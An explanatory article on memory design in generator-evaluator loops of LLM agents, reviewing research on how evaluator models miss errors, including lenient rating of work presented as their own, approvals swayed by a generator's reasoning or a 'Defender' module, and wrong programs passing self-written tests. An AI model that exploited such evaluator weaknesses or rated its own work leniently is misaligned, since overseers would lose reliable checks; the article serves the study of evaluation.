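# Shared and separate memory in generator-evaluator loops of LLM agents

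## What a generator-evaluator loop is

A generator-evaluator loop is a way to improve the output of a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text in reply to text. One part of the system, the generator, attempts a task. Another part, the evaluator, judges the attempt and returns a verdict, usually with comments, and the generator tries again. Developers use such loops for code, translation, search and technical documentation. Often a single model fills both roles under different instructions. Because an LLM carries nothing over from one step to the next by itself, the developer also decides what earlier work each role reads, and whether the roles share one record or have separate ones.

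### Calls without memory

A program uses an LLM by sending it text, called the prompt, and receiving text back. Each exchange is a call to an API (application programming interface), the channel through which one program uses another. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless". In its example, a user asks for a joke and then asks why it is funny, so the second request has to include the joke to make sense. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default, with the developer sending the full conversation in every request. Both companies can also store the history on their servers, which saves the developer some work, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input on each call.

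The history is text and may not be accurate. According to Anthropic's documentation, the earlier replies in a conversation "don't have to come from Claude", the company's model, because the developer can write them. A prompt can therefore present somebody else's work to a model as its own, or the reverse.

LLMs process text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude. The context window is the maximum number of tokens in one call, counting both the prompt and the reply. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives a limit of up to a million tokens for the current flagship Claude models, which is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. An agent is an LLM that works through a task over many calls and uses tools such as a search engine. It can fill even a window of that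 size, since each reply becomes part of the next prompt. Many systems then replace the older text with a summary, which may drop details.

A module is a part of the system with one role, usually an LLM with its own instructions. The generator and the evaluator are both modules. A memory log is the stored text of earlier steps that the surrounding program puts into a module's prompt. Beyond its prompt, a module has only the information that training left in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

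### One loop, step by step

In outline, the program that runs the loop looks like this:

```
log = empty
repeat up to max_rounds times:
    candidate = generator(task, log)
    verdict, feedback = evaluator(task, candidate)
    if verdict is PASS:
        stop
    add candidate and feedback to log
return candidate
```

Each pass through the loop is a round, and the candidate is the answer, text or program that the generator submits in that round. In the first round the log is empty, so the generator works from the task alone. In later rounds the same line of code produces a revision, because the prompt also includes the earlier candidate and the evaluator's comments on it.

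Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a code sample for developers, runs such a loop on a small programming task. The generator has to write a stack, a list in which items are added and removed at the same end. The stack must also report its smallest item, and every operation must take the same time however long the list grows. In the first round, the generator submitted a solution that kept a second list of minimums. The evaluator had instructions to judge correctness, speed and style, not to solve the task itself, and to answer PASS only if it had no further suggestions. It found the algorithm correct but answered NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT because removing an item from an empty stack silently did nothing instead of raising an error, and because the code lacked documentation and accepted input of any type.

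For round two, the program builds a new prompt from the task, the first candidate and this feedback. The second candidate keeps the algorithm and adds error handling, documentation and a check that rejects anything except whole numbers. The check is arguably a step back, since the task doesn't restrict the stack to whole numbers. The program then calls the evaluator again with the task and the new code. A PASS ends the loop, and any other verdict starts a third round.

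In the sample, the generator's prompt contains every earlier candidate but only the latest feedback. The evaluator's prompt contains no history, so in round two it cannot compare the new code with the old or check whether the generator followed its advice. Unlike the outline above, the sample sets no limit on the number of rounds.

The log in this example lasts as long as the task. Some agents keep a log of lessons for later tasks. In an example from Anthropic's lesson on context, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes a note. On Thursday, the software inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message. The candidate and objections in a log of the current task are all relevant to that task, but a lesson from an earlier task may not apply, and the generator may have no way of telling.

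### From Self-Refine to coding agents

The two best-known early designs both date from March 2023. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model in three roles: it wrote a first output, gave feedback on it and revised it. If M is the model, x the task, y<sub>t</sub> the output of round t, fb<sub>t</sub> the feedback on it, p the instructions for each role and ‖ the joining of texts, the two repeated steps are

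fb<sub>t</sub> = M(p<sub>feedback</sub> ‖ x ‖ y<sub>t</sub>)

y<sub>t+1</sub> = M(p<sub>refine</sub> ‖ x ‖ y<sub>0</sub> ‖ fb<sub>0</sub> ‖ … ‖ y<sub>t</sub> ‖ fb<sub>t</sub>)

The revising step reads every earlier output and comment, which is meant to keep the model from repeating its mistakes. The feedback step reads only the task and the newest output. Other designs give both roles the same history. *Reflection Agents* (Gola, 2024), for example, has the generator and critic append to one list of messages.

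Madaan and colleagues ran up to four rounds of feedback and revision on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over a single attempt, though several of those scores measured the preferences of people or GPT-4 rather than correct answers. Maths scores barely rose, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so the revising step usually had no criticism to work from. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain in maths rose to more than five points.

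*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among three modules. The actor, or generator, attempts the task. The evaluator scores the trajectory, which is the sequence of reasoning steps, actions and results that leads to the candidate. The self-reflection module then reads the trajectory, the score and the stored lessons, and writes a new lesson in plain words. The actor's short-term memory holds the trajectory of its current attempt. Its long-term memory holds the lessons, usually only the last one to three because context windows were small at the time.

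One of Reflexion's tests used AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, where an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried unsuccessfully to use the lamp there. The stored lesson was to go to desk 1 and find the lamp first. After the program reset the game, the agent tried again with that lesson in its prompt and succeeded. Reflexion therefore carries lessons between attempts at the same task, but not to other tasks.

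The evaluator varied by task. In AlfWorld it was either an LLM or a hand-written rule that flagged attempts that kept repeating an action or ran past 30 actions. With the rule, the agent finished 130 of 134 tasks. For questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the answer with the correct one, which an agent outside a benchmark does not have. For programming, the model wrote its own tests. GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on another set, MBPP. Shinn and colleagues traced the fall to wrong programs that passed the model's tests. Of the MBPP programs that passed all of these tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

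They also tested the parts of the design separately on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With reflection but no tests it solved 52%, because it had no way to detect that a program was already correct and kept editing it. Tests without reflection left the score at 60%, and the two together raised it to 68%. Eight points is only four of the 50 problems, so these results at most suggest that written reflection helps little without a reliable check on whether the program is correct.

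A generator-evaluator loop resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces samples, such as images, and a second tries to tell them from real data. But training a GAN changes the weights of both networks, so that each improves against the other, whereas a generator-evaluator loop updates no weights. Shinn and colleagues call the written lesson in Reflexion a "semantic" gradient signal, after the quantity that steers weight changes in training, but the lesson changes only the prompt. If the log is deleted, the generator is exactly the model it was before round one. The evaluator does not improve between rounds either, though it may have more to read in later ones.

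In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* named this arrangement the evaluator-optimizer workflow, a name that has lasted. It recommends the workflow when a person's comments would demonstrably improve the model's output and an LLM can supply similar comments, as in literary translation. By March 2026, Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* counted it among three patterns that cover most of what the company's customers run in production, and listed generating code to meet security, performance or style requirements as a use. Because Anthropic sells models, its account is better evidence of what customers build than of how well it works. Still, Anthropic advises developers to add the loop only if they can measure an improvement, to prefer an ordinary checking program where one exists, and to cap the number of rounds, because the evaluator may keep finding minor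 faults long after quality has stopped improving.

Reliable Data Engineering's *The Engineer Who Made Claude Build a DAW in 4 Hours* (2026) reported that Anthropic engineers built a three-agent coding system along these lines. The 2023 designs are also still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a Reflexion agent that still keeps only three lessons, now to save tokens.

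### Naming and counting errors

A main reason to add an evaluator is to catch hallucinations, but researchers use the word in different ways. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for "plausible yet incorrect statements" about the world. A model hallucinates in this sense if it names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. In work on translation and summarising, the word has an older meaning, which is output that contradicts the source text or isn't supported by it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the example of a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source gives 2019.

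An answer can be a hallucination by one definition and correct by another. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues propose that every study state which reference it checks claims against. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, would narrow the term. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, they consider the model out of date rather than hallucinating.

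An evaluator can catch a contradiction with the source only if the source is in its prompt. To catch a false statement about the world, it needs knowledge from its weights or from outside the model. If it is the same model as the generator, its weights may contain the same mistake.

Studies of error detection usually report precision and recall. Suppose a program contains 10 errors, and an evaluator flags 8 places, of which 6 are real errors and 2 are false alarms. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 6/8 or 0.75. Recall is the share of the errors that it found, 6/10 or 0.60. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

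F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures. An evaluator that correctly flagged a single place in the same program would have a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18.

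## What each module can read under shared and separate logs

A memory arrangement is defined by what the program puts into each module's prompt. As in the formulas for Self-Refine, x is the task, y<sub>t</sub> is the candidate from round t, fb<sub>t</sub> is the feedback on that candidate, and ‖ means joining texts. This section also uses r<sub>t</sub> for the reasoning the generator writes down in that round, o<sub>t</sub> for the results of its tool calls, such as test output, and e<sub>t</sub> for the evaluator's own reasoning and checks.

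Counting rounds from 1, a log that belongs to the generator contains, before round t,

G<sub>t−1</sub> = r<sub>1</sub> ‖ o<sub>1</sub> ‖ y<sub>1</sub> ‖ fb<sub>1</sub> ‖ … ‖ r<sub>t−1</sub> ‖ o<sub>t−1</sub> ‖ y<sub>t−1</sub> ‖ fb<sub>t−1</sub>

and a log that belongs to the evaluator contains

E<sub>t−1</sub> = y<sub>1</sub> ‖ e<sub>1</sub> ‖ fb<sub>1</sub> ‖ … ‖ y<sub>t−1</sub> ‖ e<sub>t−1</sub> ‖ fb<sub>t−1</sub>

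A shared log, H<sub>t−1</sub>, contains everything in both. The table leaves out the instructions for each role, which come on top in every row.

| Arrangement | Generator reads in round t | Evaluator reads in round t |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn | x ‖ H<sub>t−1</sub> | x ‖ H<sub>t−1</sub> ‖ r<sub>t</sub> ‖ y<sub>t</sub>, within one reply |
| Shared log | x ‖ H<sub>t−1</sub> | x ‖ H<sub>t−1</sub> ‖ r<sub>t</sub> ‖ o<sub>t</sub> ‖ y<sub>t</sub> |
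| Two persistent logs | x ‖ G<sub>t−1</sub> | x ‖ E<sub>t−1</sub> ‖ y<sub>t</sub> |
| Fresh evaluator | x ‖ G<sub>t−1</sub> | k<sub>t</sub>, whatever the program hands over |
| Candidate only | x ‖ G<sub>t−1</sub> | y<sub>t</sub> |
| Task and candidate | x ‖ G<sub>t−1</sub> | x ‖ y<sub>t</sub> |
| Selected evidence | x ‖ G<sub>t−1</sub> | x ‖ y<sub>t</sub> ‖ s<sub>t</sub>, a summary or selection from the generator's log |

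### The arrangements in practice

In the same-turn arrangement, one prompt asks the model to write a function and then rate it. Each token an LLM writes depends on the text before it, so the rating depends on the reasoning as well as on the function. The program cannot remove anything between the function and the rating.

With a shared log, the generator and evaluator run as separate calls, but both can still read everything in the log. Some frameworks have this pattern built in. In AG2's *GroupChat*, a manager picks the next agent to speak and broadcasts that agent's message to all the others. Microsoft documents a similar group chat in which every agent sees the full history. The notation doesn't show whether the program labels the candidate as the evaluator's own earlier reply or as text from a user.

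With two persistent logs, the evaluator can check whether a new candidate meets its earlier objections, but it never reads the generator's reasoning. The coding system that Anthropic engineers built on Claude Opus 4.5 comes close to this, with modules that communicate through files. Before each chunk of work, the generator writes down what it will build and how to test it, and the evaluator sends the proposal back until the two agree. The evaluator then clicks through the running application and tests it against the agreed criteria. One chunk had 27 of them. The generator's log need not persist. An earlier version of the system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Summarising the old log didn't fix this, so the engineers started new sessions with a handover file. Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early,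 and the engineers dropped the resets.

A fresh evaluator starts every round with an empty log, while the generator keeps its own. The evaluator could still read the generator's whole log if the program quoted it in the handover. It would then see all the generator's reasoning, but presented as another agent's. The last three rows of the table are narrower choices of k<sub>t</sub>.

An evaluator that reads only the candidate has to infer the candidate's purpose. Teaching slides from UT Austin set this up with two commands in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One saves the latest code changes to a file, and the other starts a new session that reads the file and reports problems. An evaluator that also reads the task can check the candidate against the requirements, as in Self-Refine's feedback step and Anthropic's 2024 code sample.

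A program that selects evidence might pass on the test results without the reasoning, or replace the older steps with a summary. Who makes the selection matters because a summary written by the generator can carry the generator's mistakes into an otherwise separate log.

### The evaluator's prompt in round 2

Suppose the task is to count the working days, Monday to Friday, between two dates. Python's `weekday()` numbers the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, so Saturday is 5. The generator wrongly assumes the numbers run from 1 to 7 and counts every day below 6, which includes Saturdays. Song (2026) planted a bug of this kind in a business-day calculator for *Cross-Context Review*, which tests reviewing work in a session without the conversation that produced it. The rest of this example is invented. In round 1, the evaluator misses the bug and asks only for an error message when the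 dates are in the wrong order. In round 2, the generator adds the message, and the program calls the evaluator again.

| Part of the evaluator's prompt | Text in brief | Shared log | Fresh session with task and candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Check the current function for errors. | yes | yes |
| Task | Count the working days, Monday to Friday, from `start` to `end`. | yes | yes |
| Reasoning, round 1 | `weekday()` gives 6 for Saturday and 7 for Sunday, so anything below 6 is a working day. | yes | no |
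| Candidate, round 1 | A loop that counts a day if `day.weekday() < 6`. | yes | no |
| Feedback, round 1 | The weekend test is fine. Raise an error if `end` comes before `start`. | yes | no |
| Reasoning, round 2 | The weekend test has passed review, so only the error is missing. | yes | no |
| Candidate, round 2 | The same loop, plus the new error. | yes | yes |

Under the shared log, the evaluator reads the false claim about `weekday()`, then its own approval of the test, then the generator's appeal to that approval, and only then the new code. That could easily lead it to approve the test again. But the log could also help it notice the mistake, because "Saturday is 6" is a plain statement that it can check against what it knows of Python, whereas a bare `< 6` in the middle of a loop is easy to miss.

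In the fresh session, the evaluator must work out from the code alone which days the loop counts. It has no earlier approval to defend, but it may reopen a point settled in round 1.

Without the task, the evaluator would not know which days the user wants to count. If the user's firm works on Saturdays, `< 6` is correct, but an evaluator that sees only the candidate might well report it as an error.

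The instruction often changes along with the log, as it does in the review experiments in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). An evaluator given only the candidate is asked to verify it and find any errors. An evaluator also given the task is told that a user gave the prompt to an AI, which is information about the candidate's author. For a second review in the same conversation, the evaluator is thanked, told that it may have missed something, and asked to concentrate on parts it has not yet criticised. This wording comes close to ordering new objections, whether or not any errors remain.

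### Five differences at once

Moving an evaluator from a shared log to a fresh session with only the candidate changes at least five things:

- apparent authorship, that is, whether the prompt presents the candidate as the evaluator's own earlier reply
- exposure to the generator's justifications
- the length of the prompt
- knowledge of the requirements
- memory of earlier feedback

If the fresh session finds more errors, any of these could be the reason, and some may help while others hurt. To separate their effects, a researcher has to change one and keep the others fixed.

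Authorship is the easiest to vary alone. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied whether models rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own. They kept the action the same and moved it between the model's turn and the user's turn. They also distinguished this implicit cue from an explicit statement of authorship such as "you wrote this". Starting a fresh session removes the implicit cue, but the program may still include the explicit statement.

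Length is harder to separate from content. Song puts a typical production session at more than 50,000 tokens and a review in a fresh session at about 5,000. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that performance degrades as the context window fills, so a fresh evaluator might do better simply because it has less to read. Padding the short prompt with irrelevant text to match the length of the long one would help control for this.

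Song's experiments show how easily these factors get mixed. The evaluator in the original conversation had the user's request, and the fresh one did not. Song acknowledges that this comparison changes both the context and the information about the task. The review language also differed by accident. The model reviewed the Korean material in Korean when it continued the conversation but in English when it started a new one.

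In another experiment, Song varied the evaluator's memory of earlier feedback more directly (*More Rounds, More Noise*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs and documents twice, in a new session each time. The second prompt contained the questions from the first review, those questions with answers from a model in the author's role, or nothing from the first review. F1 over both reviews was 0.303 with questions and answers, 0.293 with questions alone and 0.263 with nothing, all lower than the 0.376 of a single review. The advantage of memory comes partly from the scoring, because an evaluator without memory tends to report the same error again and Song counted each repeat against precision. Memory also did some harm in pilot runs, where evaluators that had read the answers began to criticise the answers instead of the work.

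Two programs can turn the same log into different prompts. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that one program may list actions, tool results and errors in separate fields while another flattens them into a chat, and that programs also differ in what they delete when the history gets too long. They call a difference an "uncontrolled confound" if it affects the result but is neither part of what a study compares nor varied on purpose. A developer choosing between two complete designs can accept such confounds, because they only need to know which design works better. But the confounds are a problem for anyone who wants to know whether to hide the reasoning, shorten the prompt or withhold the task.

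### buddyMe, a system with three layers of memory

Real systems often mix these arrangements. *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes buddyMe, an open-source agent framework from May 2026 with three layers of memory that enter the prompt at different points. Working memory is the current session's conversation. Episodic memory is a file of results from finished subtasks, which the program passes to the next subtask. Long-term memory is a set of notes about the user, kept between sessions and loaded when a task begins. Each note has a score that rises when the agent uses the note and falls when it goes unused.

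A program can store a log without putting it into a prompt. An early version of buddyMe recorded the conversation correctly but never passed it to the component that ran the tasks, so every turn started without the earlier conversation. In a test where the agent wrote a travel guide to Beijing, each subtask had its own message list, and the agent read one file eight or nine times.

buddyMe's evaluator has a separate client, meaning its own connection to an LLM with its own conversation. Wang and colleagues describe it as sharing no context with the module that does the work. In the terms used here, though, it works from selected evidence. Its prompt includes a requirement document, the generated files and the output from running them, and it also judges the record of tool calls.

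Some of that evidence comes from the generator's side. The generator drafts the requirement document, including the criteria for success. The evaluator reviews the draft before work starts, but if they haven't agreed after three rounds, the program adopts the generator's latest version. After the work is finished, a module called the Defender argues the generator's case in up to 200 characters per round, and the evaluator scores the work again. The mistaken belief about Saturdays could therefore reach the evaluator through the requirement document or the Defender's arguments, even though the generator and evaluator never share a log.

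Wang and colleagues say that scores averaged 0.12 too high on a 0-to-1 scale when the two roles shared a client, and that separate clients removed the bias. They report no experiment behind the figure, and give neither the number of tasks nor the human scores that would show which ratings were too high. Their published tests also used different models for the two roles, DeepSeek-v4-pro for the work and GLM-5.1 for the evaluation, so the tests may not separate the effect of the model from that of the log. The figure is therefore weak evidence that separation reduces bias. The system is more useful as an example of how much can pass between two "isolated" modules.

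### Verification Transport: the same work with less evidence

A cleaner experiment keeps the work fixed and changes only what the evaluator can read about it. Sheshanarayana and Goli ran one in November 2026, described in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* They measured whether a correct verdict stays correct when the evaluator sees the same work in less detail, a property they named Verification Transport.

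They took 2,203 cases from four benchmarks of agent behaviour. Depending on the benchmark, the evaluator had to decide whether a step was correct, whether a trajectory was safe, which of two trajectories was better, or whether an agent had done its job without obeying instructions hidden in its sources. No agent ran again. From each recorded trajectory, a program made up to seven views:

- the full record
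- a view that merges several tool calls and their results into one larger action
- a view that shows part of the work as delegated, with only the returned result
- a view that cuts the older history and keeps the recent steps
- three restored views, one for each reduced view, with the hidden steps put back

Seven models from the Gemini, GPT-OSS, Gemma and Llama families served as evaluators. Each model evaluated the same work, on the same task and by the same criterion, in every view. The view with a cut history replaces the older steps with a marker rather than a written summary, so a good summary might preserve more.

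The failure rate covers only verdicts that were correct with the full record:

failure rate = (correct with the full record, but wrong or missing with the reduced view) / (correct with the full record)

The rate was 31.0% with merged steps, 30.9% with delegated work and 20.3% with a cut history. It depended heavily on the evaluator's procedure. The figures in brackets are the part of each rate that comes from cases where the evaluator gave no usable verdict.

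| Evaluator's procedure | Merged steps | Delegated work | Cut history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 16.4% (0.7) | 17.3% (0.8) | 14.1% (0.9) |
| Judge only if the evidence is sufficient, otherwise abstain | 34.5% (24.0) | 34.0% (23.6) | 18.7% (7.8) |
| Judge, or request the hidden steps first | 25.0% (7.5) | 23.6% (7.0) | 18.2% (5.0) |
| Audit an earlier verdict, and abstain if necessary | 49.3% (39.9) | 50.2% (41.0) | 30.7% (19.1) |

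Direct judgement looks the most robust largely because the evaluator almost never abstained. On the two benchmarks with a plain good-or-bad verdict, direct evaluators that had correctly rejected a trajectory approved it in 41.3% of cases once some steps were hidden. The reverse error, rejecting a good trajectory they had approved before, occurred in only 6.6% of cases. We would expect this difference if the hidden steps contained the evidence of the fault. In a loop, a false approval is usually worse than an abstention because it ends the work with the error still in place.

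The instruction to abstain can largely determine the result. On AgentDojo, the benchmark with hidden instructions, merging steps made Gemini 3.7 Flash lose 6.4% of its correct verdicts when it judged directly and 95.2% when it first had to consider whether the evidence was sufficient. Letting evaluators ask for the missing steps helped less than one might hope, and they did so in only 37.4% of the reduced views.

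Some of the lost verdicts were probably correct only by luck. On ATBench, the safety benchmark, evaluators that first considered the evidence reached a balanced accuracy of only 55% to 65% with the full record, where guessing would give 50%. The failure rate covers only verdicts that were initially correct, so it counts every changed verdict as a loss, including changes unrelated to the missing evidence.

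Restoring the hidden steps brought back 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. To find out how much of the recovery was due to a second try, Sheshanarayana and Goli ran a smaller test with two of the models on two of the benchmarks. Asking again with the same reduced evidence recovered 22.5% to 33.1% of the lost verdicts. Adding the names of the hidden actions and tools, without their contents, recovered 34.0% to 53.9%, well below the 73.6% to 82.5% recovered by restoring the exact steps.

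## Why models judge their own work leniently

Missing evidence explains only some false approvals, because evaluators also pass faulty work when everything they need is in the prompt. How much this matters depends on the share of wrong candidates the evaluator catches. Suppose 70% of a generator's candidates are right and the evaluator passes 90% of the right ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 700 are right and 630 of those pass. The other 300 are wrong, and the table shows three possible catch rates.

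| Wrong candidates caught | Wrong candidates that pass | All candidates that pass | Share of passed candidates that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 690 | 91% |
| 30% | 210 | 840 | 75% |
| 10% | 270 | 900 | 70% |

An evaluator with a catch rate of 10% passes nine candidates in ten whether they are right or wrong, so its verdict carries no information. At 30%, it gives the correct verdict on 72% of all candidates. That sounds respectable, but approving everything would score 70%. In general, if p is the share of candidates that are right, a the share of right ones that pass and c the share of wrong ones that the evaluator catches, then

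P(right | passed) = a·p / (a·p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

Researchers have proposed several reasons for a low catch rate, often grouping them under a single name, such as self-bias. The table separates four of these reasons because they require different remedies.

| Cause | Do separate logs remove it? | Does a different model as evaluator remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt presents the candidate as the evaluator's own work | Mostly | Largely, in tests on code |
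| The evaluator prefers text from its own model | No | Yes, but the effect is usually small |
| The evaluator tends to approve anybody's work | No | No |
| The evaluator has the same false beliefs as the generator | No | Partly |

### Work presented as the evaluator's own

In a March 2026 study, Khullar and colleagues compared three ways of asking a model to rate a patch, a proposed change to a program's code. In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it in one reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the new-context format, the patch is in a user's message with no conversation before it. The patches addressed real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, to get plenty of plausible but wrong patches, and used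 the benchmark's tests to determine which patches were correct.

The study measured the ratings by AUROC, the probability that the evaluator rates a randomly chosen correct patch above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect evaluator scores 1. The AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. These figures are for a single evaluator (Claude Sonnet 4 according to the text, GPT-5 according to a caption), not an average over the ten models in the study. The newest of those models date from August 2025. All ten showed the bias in at least one setting, though not in every setting. Most of the drop in AUROC came from wrong patches, whose ratings rose more than those of correct ones.

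When the patches came from another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the same-turn and the previous-turn format, so the format alone did not cause the leniency. In these coding tests, the evaluator became lenient only when it had written the patch and the conversation presented the patch as its own. Developers who test an evaluator on a stored collection of patches written by others will measure 0.99 and may expect the same result when the evaluator reviews its own patches.

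Simply telling the model who wrote a patch had little effect. Average scores typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the model was told "you wrote this", "another model wrote this" or nothing about authorship. When Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating a patch's security risk, the bias did not change consistently.

A later experiment suggests that stated authorship matters somewhat. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the ingredients were fixed sentences, no selection could show a model's writing style. Each evaluator saw the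 same selections labelled either as its own or as the work of "another language model". The label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points, and all ten models gave higher scores under it. Who had really made the selection hardly mattered. Under the "own" label, evaluators gave their own selections an average of 4.92 and other models' selections 4.91.

The two results are close relative to the scales used. The average gap between the labels was 0.42 points, or 7% of the seven-point scale's range, while half a point is 5% of the range in the coding study. A label may also affect the score more when the task is selecting story ingredients, because that task has no right answer. A developer who starts a fresh session would still do well to leave out any statement about the author. Attributing the candidate to another model lowers the scores, but the experiment doesn't show that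 the lower scores are more accurate.

A related effect appears while a model is still writing. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and let the model continue. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the answer given is 3. When the 3 was in the user's message, the model objected and gave the answer 2. When the 3 was in its own reply, the model ended the reply there. The benchmark also contains 1,313 school maths solutions with planted mistakes and 448 solutions with mistakes that LLMs had really made. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

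blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when an error appears in its own reply instead of a user's message. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain this gap, since the models corrected the same errors when a user seemed to have made them.

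Tsui appended "Wait" after the error, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model. Reasoning models, which learn to write out long working before they answer, had little or no blind spot to begin with. Tsui attributes the difference to training examples. In five common collections for non-reasoning models, the median example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that could mark a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%.

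The figure of 64.5% is weak evidence of how many errors an evaluator would miss in practice, because it comes from planted errors. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers, and moved them into a user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may not have known enough to catch the rest. Tsui also didn't ask the models to review anything, whereas an evaluator is told to look for errors, and that instruction might work somewhat like "Wait". The same difference could explain why the two studies seem to disagree about reasoning, since Tsui measured whether a model corrects itself as it writes, and Khullar and colleagues measured whether it rates finished work accurately. A model could be good at correcting itself and still rate its finished work leniently.

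Separate logs remove most of this cause, because the evaluator then receives the candidate as somebody else's text. Where the text appears in the context probably matters more than whether the log is shared. Khullar and colleagues suggest moving the transcript and the action together into a new context, so an evaluator could read the generator's whole log and still avoid the bias. They did not test this on conversations with many turns, where an evaluator has more chances to infer that the work is its own.

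### Preference for text from the same model

Even in a fresh session, an evaluator might favour wording that is typical of its own model. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported this preference in news summaries, and it was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. Some researchers took this as evidence that models favour their own work because they recognise it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested a simpler explanation. A model that answered a question wrongly probably doesn't know the answer, so it may well be guessing when it has to choose between its own wrong answer and a right one. An evaluator that guessed at random would choose its own answer half the time, even with no preference for itself. As a control, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the evaluator's wrong answer with another model's wrong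 answer to the same question, and counted only the difference between the two cases as self-preference.

Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. The remaining 10.4% was very uneven.

| Evaluator and task | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from the control, in points |
|---|---|---|
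| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths (MATH500) | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The last row comes from a repeat of the 2024 experiment. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's, and GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. Larger models tended to have more self-preference left after the control, but they also make fewer mistakes, so there are fewer cases to measure. The result for Qwen2.5 72B is based on 20 questions. Most of the models are several generations old.

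The story experiment tested newer models. When Chae and colleagues removed all labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the other models' selections. But nearly all the other evaluators also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and each evaluator's strictness, and excluding two evaluators that gave almost everything similar scores.

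Evaluators may instead share a taste for model-written text in general. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. The models favoured their own descriptions by only 1.9 percentage points more than each text's general appeal would predict, with a margin of error that includes zero. But all five preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them in 77% to 95% of cases, compared with 36% for human judges. If this holds for newer models, using another company's model as the evaluator would do little to catch text that is fluent but wrong.

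The evidence is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judged medical conversations, including their own. As a group, they ranked their own conversations higher than outside judges did, and the result held for each model at all four lengths tested, from two to eight turns. This comparison holds the quality of the conversations fixed, but it can't separate a model's preference for its own wording from its agreement with its own medical opinions. Żatuchin raises the same problem about an experiment in which models chose between a text found by search and one they had written, since a model's own text repeats claims the model already treats as true.

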